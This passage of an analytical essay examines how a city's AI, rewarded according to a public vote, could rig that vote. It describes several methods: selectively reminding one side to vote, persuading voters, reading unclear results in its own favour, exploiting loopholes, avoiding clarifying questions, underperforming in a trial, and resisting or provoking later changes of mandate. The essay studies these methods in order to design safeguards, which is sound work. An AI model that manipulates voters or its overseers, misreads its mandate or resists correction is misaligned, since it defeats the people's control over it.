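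Some residents would also ask the city's AI how to vote, starting the openly persuasive conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes midterm voters who used AI to research their ballots and even decide whom to vote for. If one voter in 20 asked the city's AI shortly before the vote, half of those who asked favoured flood protection, and the answers were as effective as Kalla's open conversation, about 470 people would switch, which would raise the chance of a road mandate to 0.60.

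## Changing who takes part

An AI can reverse the result of a vote by changing who turns out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that of 1,000 residents, 520 favour flood protection and 480 favour road repair. If half of each group votes, flood protection wins by 260 to 240. If the AI reminds only the road supporters to vote and their turnout rises to 55%, road repair wins by 264 to 260. If the AI had reminded everyone and turnout had risen to 55% in both groups, flood protection would have won by 286 to 264.

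If road repair is losing 260 to 240, it needs 21 new voters or 11 converts to win, since each convert moves the margin by two. But reminding supporters to vote doesn't require changing their minds, and few people would object to a reminder.

The AI could also change the result knowing only where residents live. Suppose that 400 of the residents live by the river and 340 of them want flood protection, while 420 of the other 600 want road repair. If turnout is 50% everywhere, flood protection wins by 260 to 240. If the AI reminds everyone who lives away from the river to vote and turnout there rises to 60%, road repair wins by 282 to 278. The method is inefficient because some of the reminders bring out supporters of flood protection, so 60 extra voters improve the margin for road repair by only 24.

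Suppose the 90,000 voters in the larger city are half of its eligible residents, and that those residents are evenly divided between the two jobs. Raising turnout among road supporters by one percentage point adds 900 votes. That moves the margin by about a point and raises the chance of a road mandate from 0.50 to 0.60, as much as converting 450 people would. The same 900 votes have a larger effect when turnout is low. If only 18,000 residents had been going to vote, the extra votes would move the margin by nearly five points.

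### Election control

Computer scientists use the term "election control" for tampering with the structure of an election, including who votes in it. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick began the study of its computational difficulty in 1992. *Insight into Voting Problem Complexity Using Randomized Classes* (2022) defines control by adding voters as the problem of deciding whether adding at most *k* voters from a set of unregistered voters *W* to the set of registered voters *V* can make a preferred candidate *p* win.

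For the 1,000 residents, *V* is the 500 who would vote anyway, *W* is the 500 who would stay at home, and *p* is road repair. The answer is yes if *k* is at least 21, and the obvious plan is to add road supporters.

Control by deleting voters is the same problem, except that people are removed from *V*. PsyPost's *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* reports that some anonymous advertisers have tried a crude form of it by falsely telling people they could vote by text message. If a city's AI were supposed to remind everyone to vote but left out supporters of the flood option, the result would again be 264 to 260 for roads.

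With more than two options, some voting rules make the calculation hard. Suppose each voter has to approve a fixed number of options. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (2010) proves that an organiser can efficiently work out whom to add if that number is one, two or three, but that doing so is computationally hard if it is four or more. With four approvals, each added voter who approves of roads also helps three rivals, so the organiser has to find a combination of voters whose other approvals don't elect a rival.

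Such results concern the worst case. On standard assumptions, no method quickly finds the answer in every possible election, but a method may still work in most real ones or come close to the best plan. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013), in *Weighted Electoral Control*, found efficient approximations for many of the hard cases in elections where some votes count for more than others. An AI that gains from any improvement in its odds doesn't need the best plan. The problem also isn't hard when only roads and floods are on the ballot. Even when it is hard, the vote can still be riggable, because the definition depends on what the available policies would do, not on how long it takes to find them.

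The formal model also assumes that the organiser, or "chair", knows every voter's preferences, as *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) explains. The city's AI would have to guess them, and it couldn't be sure that a reminder would work. This uncertainty probably protects the city better than computational hardness does.

Adding one person to a vote can also bring in others, such as the rest of a household. *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2017) covers voters who come in such bundles. Even under plurality, where the option with the most votes wins, choosing whom to add to make an option win can be computationally hard with bundles of three. Stopping an option from winning is easy in the same setting. On a two-option ballot, stopping flood protection means electing road repair, unless there is a tie,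 so the AI would face the easy problem.

### What messages do to turnout

During the 2010 US congressional elections, Bond and colleagues randomised turnout messages to 61 million Facebook users and matched 6 million of them to public voting records. A message showing friends who had voted raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points more than a plain one, according to *Social networks and voter turnout*. By users' own reports, the difference was 2.08 points, which is a good reason to distrust self-reported turnout. The messages brought out about 60,000 people directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

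Those figures for the total effect come from *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), which reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. Most users saw a banner with a reminder, a link to find their polling place and the names of friends who had voted. They could also see news feed stories about friends who had used the banner. About 1% of users received neither. The researchers matched 15 million people to voting records in 13 states and found turnout of 74.08% with both kinds of message and 73.91% with neither. After they adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44.

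Each close friend assigned the banner raised a person's chance of voting by a further 0.10 points, and users had about five such friends. Jones and colleagues estimate that the messages produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends. Friends' votes would help the city's AI only if the friends agreed about roads, since evenly split votes would cancel out. But people in one house face the same river and potholes, and *Social networks and voter turnout* cites an experiment in which 60% of the effect of a doorstep appeal passed to the other voter in the household.

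Both Facebook experiments used neutral messages, whereas Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020. Over eight months, the campaign showed each person it reached an average of 754 advertisements. It had no effect on overall turnout, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers added this comparison to their plan after seeing early-voting data. If the effect is real, an attempt to persuade voters also changed who voted.

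Kling and Stratmann found a similar effect for partisan automated phone calls in the 2014 midterms, which added three votes for every thousand people called. Applied to the city, with its even forecast and 4-point uncertainty, these results give the following odds:

| Message | Effect on turnout (percentage points) | Chance of a road mandate if the AI matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook message showing friends, 2010 | +0.39, compared with a plain message | 0.54 |
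| Facebook banner and feed, 2012 | +0.24 | 0.52 |
| Partisan automated calls, 2014 | +0.3 | 0.53 |
| Online campaign, 2020 | +0.4 on one side, −0.3 on the other | 0.57 |

The last column assumes that the AI reaches every road supporter and, in the last row, every flood supporter too. These gains are small and would matter only in a close vote. Other forms of contact can do more. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) reports effects of roughly 1% to 10% in other mobilisation experiments. A five-point increase in participation among road supporters would raise the chance of a road mandate to about 0.88.

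In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable change in turnout. Their results rule out more than 8.7 extra voters per $1,000 of advertising, so 900 extra voters would have cost at least $103,000. But nearly half of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, so the experiment is weak evidence about reminders. A city's AI could send those through the city's own channels for almost nothing.

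### AI conversations and taking part

There is less evidence on whether AI assistants change turnout. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose most among those who weren't already certain to vote. These supporters rated their likelihood of voting 4 to 5 points higher than similar supporters who had talked to the rival's advocate. The effect on real turnout could be much smaller, given the gap between Facebook users' reported and actual voting.

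A neutral assistant may not change turnout. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some of their 1,463 Californian participants a chatbot that answered questions from the official guide to the 2024 ballot measures, while the rest used the guide itself. Chatbot users spent longer looking up the issues they cared about, but they were no more likely to report having voted.

The strongest evidence that AI can move people to act comes from experiments with petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models talked to British adults about one of eight real petitions for an average of seven minutes. Participants could then go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second,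 compared with conversations on a neutral topic.

The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. The methods that worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures also differed. Telling the model to focus on information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. An AI trying to get a road mandate could therefore give flood supporters facts about roads and help road supporters plan their trip to the polls.

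Signing the petition took a minute or two and came straight after a conversation that participants were paid to have. Getting someone to vote in three weeks' time is harder, but joining an online consultation through a link in the chat is much more like signing a petition.

### Open deliberations

In an open deliberation on a platform such as Polis, anyone who hears about it may take part, but few do. Suppose that 3,600 of the city's 180,000 eligible residents would join, half from each side. The AI then talks to 5,000 road supporters who weren't going to join, and 640 of them (12.8%) join. This gives roads a lead of 15 points. In the citywide vote, the same 640 people would have moved the margin by 0.7 points.

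The AI may not need to talk to anyone if it runs the recommender that decides who sees the invitation. Suppose 6% of those who see it join. If the AI shows the same neutral invitation to 40,000 road supporters and 20,000 flood supporters, then 2,400 road supporters and 1,200 flood supporters take part, although nobody is turned away.

Even when no recommender steers who takes part, the people who accept an invitation differ from those who don't. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to a study that paid people to deactivate their accounts. About 6% clicked on the invitation, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample, which was more liberal and more engaged than Facebook users in general. Six weeks away from Facebook reduced people's political activity, mostly online, but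 had almost no effect on turnout, which suggests that platforms affect online participation more than voting.

The scoring method in Anthropic's public constitution offers some protection against changes in who takes part, because it multiplies the agreement rates of the opinion groups. If 90% of the road group and 20% of the flood group agree with "Repair the roads first", the statement scores 0.18 however many road supporters join. A simple count would show 55% agreement if the groups were the same size, and 67% if the road group had 2,400 members and the flood group had 1,200. But the software finds the groups among those who take part, so if too few flood supporters join, they may not form a group. The method also favors statements that both groups support, so when a city has to choose between two jobs, neither may qualify.

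### Compulsory voting, weighting and neutral reminders

If everyone votes, the AI can't raise turnout on either side, and flood protection wins by 520 to 480. Compulsory voting helps even if some people ignore it. If turnout starts at 90% on both sides, road supporters need to reach almost 98% to win. That is a rise of nearly eight points, compared with about four if turnout starts at 50%, and the AI has far fewer non-voters left to remind.

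Under compulsory voting, the AI could still try to change people's minds. Compulsory voting would also bring in residents who had given the question little thought, and some of them would presumably ask the AI what to choose. Compulsion suits a short ballot better than a deliberation that takes several evenings, unless the city asks only a small panel drawn by lot to take part.

Weighting leaves participation voluntary and counts some people's answers more heavily to make up for people who didn't answer. When the AI reminded everyone who lived away from the river to vote, 60% of them did, compared with 50% of river residents. If the city scales up each area's votes to match that area's full population, the result returns to 520 to 480 for flood protection.

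This correction works because the AI chose people by area. If it can pick out road supporters within each area and raise their turnout to 60%, road repair wins by 288 to 260 on the raw count and still wins by 512 to 488 after weighting. At 55% turnout, flood protection would narrowly win after weighting, by 503 to 497. Allcott and colleagues weighted their Facebook sample by race, party, education and activity, but still warned that their estimates directly described only the people who had agreed to take part. Weighting also gives residents unequal votes, which they might accept in a consultation but not in a binding ballot. Whoever chooses the weights can affect the result, so the city should set them before voting starts, without the AI's involvement.

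A simpler measure is to have the city clerk send everyone the same reminder. This could replace reminders from the AI and weaken the effect of any it still sends. Jones and colleagues note that such messages usually have less effect in high-stakes elections, where people have already heard from many other sources.

The same reminder may not affect everyone equally. LeRoux, Langer and Plotner (2022) note in *Nonprofit Messaging and the 2020 Election* that older, richer and better-educated Americans vote more, and that non-partisan campaigns can help close the gap but have mixed results. Three British trials in *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (2024) failed to increase registration among under-registered groups. In two earlier experiments, letters assuring people that their ballots were secret had raised turnout among recently registered non-voters. Similar letters sent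 in Mississippi had no effect, as Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2017) report in *The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns*. The clerk's reminders would keep the AI from choosing whom to remind, but they might not bring river residents to the polls at the same rate as everyone else.

The AI would also keep answering residents' questions about where and when to vote. Chatbots already make many mistakes on such questions. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of queries about races for governor. With errors that common, officials would struggle to notice if the AI took slightly more care when answering road supporters. The city could avoid this by having the AI answer every question about voting procedure with a fixed text from the clerk.

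## Choosing a convenient reading of the result

After the clerk has counted the votes, someone still has to turn the result into a reward function. A vote produces a count and a deliberation usually produces a text, but neither scores every possible course of events. Even a clear win for road repair doesn't settle whether ten perfect main roads are worth more than a hundred passable side streets. If the AI fills in these details itself, it can choose the goal that is easiest to satisfy, and it doesn't have to influence any voters to do so.

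Suppose the result has a 40% chance of clearly favouring roads, a 40% chance of clearly favouring flood protection, and a 20% chance of being open to either reading. If an impartial reader chose roads in half of the unclear cases, the AI's expected score would be 5.5. An AI that reads every unclear result as roads raises the chance of a road mandate from 50% to 60% and its expected score to 6.4. It would gain the same 0.9 points by converting 450 of the 90,000 voters before an evenly balanced vote. The process is riggable because the expected reward function depends on how the AI chooses to read unclear results.

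### Three residents whose majorities conflict

A result can be unclear even if every question on the ballot is precise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. A city panel could face the same problem. Its three members agree that the AI should build a levee if a flood is likely and a levee would hold it back, and should otherwise repair roads.

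| | Is a flood likely? | Would a levee work? | Build the levee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each member's are consistent. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. If the AI follows the majority's answer in the last column, it repairs roads and can score 10. If it follows the majority's answers on the two premises and draws the conclusion itself, it builds the levee and can score only 1. If three people answered the two premises by tossing coins and then drew the right conclusion, this inconsistency would arise 3 times in 32 on average.

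There is a case for either reading. Going by the premises gives the panel a set of views it can defend, but it can produce a decision that nobody wants. In List and Pettit's second example, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of three premises (the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss is bearable), yet all three workers oppose the sacrifice because each rejects one of the premises. An interpreter could also keep the conclusion and overrule the majority on a premise, for example by recording that Ana, Ben and Ruth do not expect a flood. List and Pettit prove that any procedure resembling majority voting in certain basic ways can produce such conflicts, so a city can't avoid them by counting votes more cleverly.

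### Claims to a mandate

Elected politicians, like the AI, can choose a convenient reading of the result. In *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, Dahl (1988) criticized what he called the myth of the mandate (he also published the critique as an article in 1990). He accepted that an election gives the winner legal authority and shows whom the largest group of voters preferred, but denied that it shows that a majority chose the winner for his policies. In the landslides of 1964 and 1972, no more than 21% of survey respondents gave any one of the winner's major policies as a reason for liking him or his party. John F. Kennedy, who won in 1960 with less than half the popular vote, maintained that a margin of one vote would still be a mandate.

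The political scientist Stanley Kelley, who supplied much of Dahl's evidence, thought surveys could show why people had voted as they did. Dahl replied that this takes a complex analysis, which always arrives after the winner has told the country what the election meant. *The American Voter*, a study based mainly on interviews from 1952 and 1956, did not appear until 1960. An AI could analyse every resident's written comments on the night of the count, so a city could avoid this delay. But a fast analysis doesn't help if the analyst gains from a particular answer, and Dahl's conclusion that no elected leader is "uniquely privileged to say what an election means" also applies to the AI.

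In a referendum, people vote on a policy directly, which removes part of Dahl's objection, but the result can still leave much undecided. In 2016 British voters chose by 52% to 48% to leave the European Union, on a ballot that offered only "Leave" or "Remain" (Full Fact, *Green Party Manifesto*, 2017). According to Prospect's *Why the Brexiteers can't claim a mandate for leaving the customs union*, the government could have honoured the vote by staying in the single market and customs union or by leaving without a deal. The prime minister, Theresa May, argued that remaining in the customs union would betray the vote. Eaton (2018), in *Why the Brexiteers have no mandate for leaving the EU customs union*, objected that the Vote Leave campaign had almost entirely ignored the issue.

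Polls supported several readings of the result. *Brexit does not mean whatever May wants* (Ashworth-Hayes, 2017) discusses a poll in which 72% of Leave voters called immigration the most important issue in the talks, yet half would have accepted free movement in return for access to the European market. The choice of reading mattered more because the result was narrow. If one in 25 Leave voters would rather have stayed than left on some particular terms, and no Remain voter preferred those terms to staying, then no majority preferred those terms to staying.

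Some of the mandate was still clear. LSE's *Parliament has a strong and clear mandate for Brexit* (2017) notes that more than 85% of votes in the following year's general election went to parties that promised to respect the result. Full Fact cites survey research in which the vast majority of people who cared most about immigration or sovereignty had voted Leave. It is hard to argue from this that voters wanted to remain, or that they had decided the question of the customs union. Likewise, after a 60–40 vote for roads over floods, the city plainly knows which job to give its AI. The ballot leaves room for a convenient reading in the details it omits, and the more details it omits, the more room there is.

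### Slogans and rules

Deliberations that collect free text make it even easier to choose a convenient reading. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that these exercises gather slogans like "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a political camp or a detailed position on child welfare. A system that has only the words can't tell which, so whoever controls the framing can supply the meaning. The paper also cites "The AI should be fun", from the public constitution exercise, as a principle that nobody could apply consistently. Edelman and colleagues would rather interview people about what they attend to when they make hard choices and record that in a structured form, though they concede that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

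A city can find out how vague a text is before anyone votes on it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask a varied group of people whether a policy permits each of a set of concrete cases. If the average answer is *x*, on a scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (permitted), the ambiguity of that case is

$$d=4x(1-x)$$

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion divides evenly, and the policy's score is the average over all cases. Suppose residents consider whether "safer streets" allows the AI to resurface a road that floods twice a year. If their answers average 0.6, this case scores 0.96, and if they average 0.9, it scores 0.36.

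Dong and colleagues found no sign that vague wording wins a text more support in public deliberations, though drafters sometimes use it for that purpose. In four Polis datasets, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader agreement, and in a British experiment they drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings without winning over opponents. The evidence is correlational, and language models simulated the people who judged the cases. On a separate set of policies, the rank correlation between simulated and human scores was 0.48. Still, a city that insists on precise wording probably gives up little agreement.

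Models disagree about texts too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models judge whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules adapted from a constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the cases. They then used another model to redraft five disputed rules, which almost eliminated disagreement between different ways of reading them.

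In at least one case, consistency came with a weaker rule. A rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that they must not "promote or condone" it. A reply that never mentions torture satisfies the new version, but arguably not the old one. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning, so an AI that redrafted its own mandate for clarity might make it easier to satisfy without anyone objecting.

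### Loopholes and unasked questions

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models interpret ambiguous requests in ways that serve the goals they were given. They told each model to keep as many objects as it could but to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object, and it did so whether it had ten objects or 10,000. When asked separately what the user wanted, it always answered more than one, so it had not misunderstood the request.

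Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally gave more than one object, but it exploited a different loophole. In a card game, the scoring rules had the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how one groups the conditions. The researchers presented each rule twice, with the payoffs swapped the second time, so a model that always grouped the conditions the same way would gain nothing on average. Claude changed its grouping to suit the payoffs more often than the other commercial models, though far from always.

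The researchers gave these models their conflicting goal, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment shows that a model can distinguish what people meant from what it would prefer them to have meant, and then act on the preference. A city could adapt the card-game test by giving its AI the same consultation report twice, once with roads as the easier job and once with flood protection, and checking whether the interpretation changes.

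An AI can also keep a convenient reading by not asking what residents meant. It can score 10 by reading "safer streets" as better surfaces, but if it asks and residents are equally likely to give either answer, its expected score is only 5.5. Armstrong and colleagues' simulated agent avoided asking its parents for the same reason.

In most research on clarifying questions, the agent does better by asking. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that agents with unclear goals would complete about 15 percentage points more of their tasks if they received the information they requested. Training can encourage agents to ask, as in *CLEAT* (2026), where the agent asked a question first on 85.6% of vague instructions. But such training works by rewarding agents for finding out what the user wants, and the city's AI loses reward by finding out.

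The AI's silence would also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure to ask. In *LHAW* (2026), Google's Gemini models had no stake in the answer but still asked too little in 31% of the runs in which they asked anything, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked needless questions in 38%.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An AI could treat the wording of its mandate as a clue to what people wanted instead of as the goal itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) worked out a mathematical version of this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass, and she doesn't think of lava. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight into any lava it meets.

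Their robot assumes that Alice chose her reward function because it would work well in the environment she had in mind. If *R*\* is what she really wants, R̃ is what she wrote and M̃ is that environment, then

$$P(\tilde R\mid R^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R^*(h)\mid\tilde R,\tilde M]\big)$$

The expectation is the true value of the history *h* that results when a robot pursues R̃ in M̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot combines this likelihood with its prior to calculate the probability of each *R*\*. Because M̃ contains no lava, reward functions that penalise lava fit what Alice wrote as well as ones that ignore it. The robot is therefore uncertain whether lava is bad, so it avoids it.

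A city might get similar protection. Suppose residents vote for smoother roads during a dry summer. In the dry conditions they had in mind, a goal that also values working drains would have led to much the same work. The AI should therefore keep treating that goal as a possible meaning of the vote and not pave over the drains.

The method does less to stop the AI from favoring the easy job. Let *p* be the probability that "safer streets" meant flood protection, and suppose that work on one job scores nothing under the other job's reward function. The AI then expects 10(1 − *p*) from roads and *p* from flood protection, so it repairs roads unless *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward function. If scores rise in proportion to effort, the AI would then spend ten elevenths of its effort on flood protection, even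 if residents probably meant roads. They acknowledge that such caution has a drawback, since their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

Inverse reward design can be uninfluenceable at this step, because what residents meant is already settled when the AI reads their words. This holds only if the city fixes both the prior and the model of how residents choose their words, since an AI that could adjust either one could infer whatever it liked. The method also assumes a single designer with a true goal, whose mistakes follow no systematic pattern. Ana, Ben and Ruth don't share a single intention, and a slogan repeated by a whole political camp is a systematic distortion.

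### Taking the choice away from the AI

The alternative is for someone or something else to settle unclear results. With the odds given at the start, the possibilities compare as follows:

| What settles an unclear result | Chance of a road mandate | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's own choice | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| An interpreter who picks roads half the time | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| A rule fixed in advance that favours each job equally often | 0.5 | 5.5 |
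| A second vote with even odds | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| A rule that doubt counts against the AI | 0.4 | 4.6 |

In every row except the first, the AI's preferred reading makes no difference, so this step is unriggable as long as the AI can't interfere with it. The AI can still send leaflets or selective reminders before the vote, and each remedy has its own weak points.

An interpreter with no stake could be the city clerk or a second AI whose reward doesn't depend on the outcome. If it is an AI, the choice of model matters, because the five models that He and colleagues tested all tended to read rules broadly, but to different degrees, and several read particular rules narrowly. The city should therefore choose its interpreter before the vote. It should also keep the first AI from briefing the interpreter or summarising the comments. Either would leave the process riggable, because one clerk is much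 easier to influence than 450 voters.

Rules fixed before the vote leave less to interpret. *The many meanings of Brexit* (Trueblood, 2026) contrasts the 2016 referendum with Britain's 2011 referendum on the voting system, for which Parliament had already drafted the law that would take effect if voters said yes. A city could do the same by attaching a complete reward function to each option. Dong and colleagues recount that after Quebec's disputed 1995 independence referendum, Canada passed a law that lets the House of Commons judge whether a proposed referendum question is clear enough.

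General rules of interpretation help less. In the experiments by He and colleagues, telling the models how to read usually reduced disagreement, but some instructions helped with one rule and not another. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who explained that rules of interpretation are themselves general rules, written in words that need interpreting. An AI that applies them therefore has another choice it could make in its own favour.

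Fixing the rule in advance also lets the AI work out which answers to change. Suppose the city has announced that it will go by the panel's premises, and the panel's answers produce a mandate for the levee. The AI can switch the mandate to roads by persuading Ana that a flood is unlikely, which removes the majority for the first premise. Ana already opposes the levee, so her conclusion doesn't change and she has little reason to resist.

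Another possible rule comes from contract law, where courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it, because that party could have made it clear. Similarly, when a result is unclear, a city could assign its AI the job on which the AI expects the lower score. This reverses the AI's incentive to stay silent, since it now expects a score of 1 if it says nothing and 5.5 if residents explain what they meant. However, residents who did mean roads get a levee whenever their answer was unclear. The process also remains riggable if the AI can argue that a result is beyond doubt or disguise which job is hard for it. For example, an AI that deliberately did badly in a trial of road repair might convince the city that roads were the hard job, and then be assigned roads whenever the result was unclear.

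Going back to the voters has the best claim to legitimacy, because the people who gave the instruction say what it meant. *Prospect* proposed a fresh Brexit referendum on a particular version of leaving. But a second vote gives the AI another campaign to influence, and the AI must not decide when to hold it. If the AI could declare any defeat unclear and call one more vote with the same even odds, the chance of a road mandate would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and its expected score to 7.75. The clerk could prevent this by applying a test fixed in advance, such as a maximum ambiguity score.

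Edelman and colleagues warn that asking for clarification only defers the problem if nobody has decided what would count as an adequate answer. A second ballot asking whether "safer streets" meant "resilient streets" would not help the city. A better ballot would ask whether the AI should resurface the high street or raise the levee beside it.

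## Following an earlier vote or ongoing votes

Even a clear vote result can go out of date. A city that votes for roads in a dry year may want levees after the next flood, so it has to decide whether its AI will keep to the first vote or follow each new one.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because it cannot change what is already written. If it has to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour's time, it can write the note itself. The first case resembles a vote held before the AI enters service, and the second resembles one held while the AI is at work.

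Binding the AI to the first vote removes its reason to influence later votes only if those votes have no power over it. If residents can vote to replace the AI, it has a reason to stop them. Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve that goal, because the goal is less likely to be met once the agent stops pursuing it. Giving an agent a new goal affects the old goal much as shutting the agent down would, since a different agent takes over.

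### Judging the future by the present mandate

Suppose the city's AI works for four years, with one vote at the start and another after two years. In each two-year period, it can earn up to 10 points under a road mandate or up to 1 point under a flood mandate. Road work earns nothing under the flood mandate, and flood work earns nothing under the road mandate. Each mandate has a 50% chance of winning the second vote. If the AI gives up 0.5 points, it can send leaflets that shift the odds by ten percentage points in either direction.

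A standard agent, which collects whatever reward is on offer at the time, would send leaflets for roads even if the first vote had gone to flood protection. The shift would earn it 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9 points.

Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs able to rewrite their own code. A current-reward-function agent judges the whole future by the reward function it has now. If *S*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at step *t* and Θ<sub>k</sub> is the reward function in force at the present step *k*, the agent maximises

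$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

where a standard agent would use Θ<sub>t</sub>, the reward function in force at each later step. An AI with a flood mandate then gains nothing by turning itself into a road repairer, because repaired roads are worth nothing under its present reward function.

Such an agent may still have an incentive to keep its current goal, depending on whether it takes later goal changes into account. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the agent starts with a mistaken preference for rocks. An agent that anticipates goal changes avoids the user who would correct it and goes on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if it will pursue its current goal to the end has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles that change its reward function, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

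The table shows the most that each AI would pay for the ten-point shift, and which job it would campaign for.

| AI | First vote chose roads | First vote chose floods |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.9, for roads | 0.9, for roads |
| Anticipates changes of goal | 1.0, for roads | 0.1, for floods |
| Ignores changes of goal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bound to the first vote | Nothing | Nothing |

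The AI that anticipates changes defends whatever mandate it has, but it would give up ten times as much to keep an easy mandate as a hard one. To keep a road mandate, it would give up slightly more than the standard agent would, because the standard agent could still earn a point for flood protection if roads lost.

Everitt and colleagues would choose between the two kinds of agent based on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let people change it. A city that intends to vote again needs the kind that ignores changes, but it may not be able to choose directly, because the training method can determine which kind it gets. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action by its present estimates, may naturally produce agents that ignore changes. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that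 anticipate them.

An AI that ignores changes also fails to prepare for them. It might strip the surface from every main road in the second year, planning to relay it in the third. If flood protection then won the vote, the city would be left with gravel roads. Half-finished work could also affect the vote. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research showing that people persist with a failing course of action once they have invested in it. The AI could entrench its mandate this way without any incentive to do so.

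### When a vote changes more than the AI's goal

The reassuring result for agents that ignore changes depends on two assumptions. The reward function must be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent's score must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force at the time.

A public vote is unlikely to be private. If residents choose flood protection, the council will probably move money from asphalt to levees as well as giving the AI new instructions. Suppose this would leave enough in the roads budget for only 4 points of road repair in the second half. An AI with a road mandate that ignores changes of goal imagines that it will still be repairing roads after the vote, whoever wins. Without leaflets it expects

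$$10+0.5\times10+0.5\times4=17$$

and with them

$$10-0.5+0.6\times10+0.4\times4=17.1$$

So it sends the leaflets. It has no interest in protecting its goal, but it does have an interest in protecting its budget.

Laws and private behaviour can have the same effect. A vote for flood protection might lead to a ban on paving near the river, or cause contractors to sell their road rollers. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that changes a visible reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. The city's AI might similarly want a secure mandate to build roads, because suppliers offer better terms to a customer they expect to keep.

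An AI that anticipates changes of mandate also has a reason to influence the vote if the vote would reveal something useful about the world. For example, the AI could learn which streets flood or where the potholes are from residents' reactions to a proposed mandate, so it might provoke a change of mandate to see how they respond. An AI that ignores changes doesn't have this reason, provided its designers make it plan as if it will never observe later mandates.

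The city could fix a budget for all four years that would pay for either job, so that the second vote changes little except the AI's instructions. The city can't stop contractors and householders from reacting, but it may not need to. In the example, the AI doesn't interfere with the vote as long as a defeat would reduce road repair by less than 5 points.

### Making refusal free

Penalising an AI for ignoring a new mandate, or rewarding it for accepting one, can backfire. Hudson describes a grid in which an agent on its way to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere blocks these requests. If the designers penalise refusal, the agent makes a detour to press the button. If they reward acceptance, it goes back to trigger requests that would not otherwise occur. Similarly, a city that penalised its AI for disobeying votes could give it a reason to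 prevent them, and rewarding it for each change of mandate could give it a reason to provoke them.

Hudson's remedy lets the agent refuse any change of goal at no cost, so that paying to prevent one is pointless. It then rewards the agent for each action as if it had refused, whether it did or not, and adds a small bonus δ if it accepted:

$$R_C=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{accept}]$$

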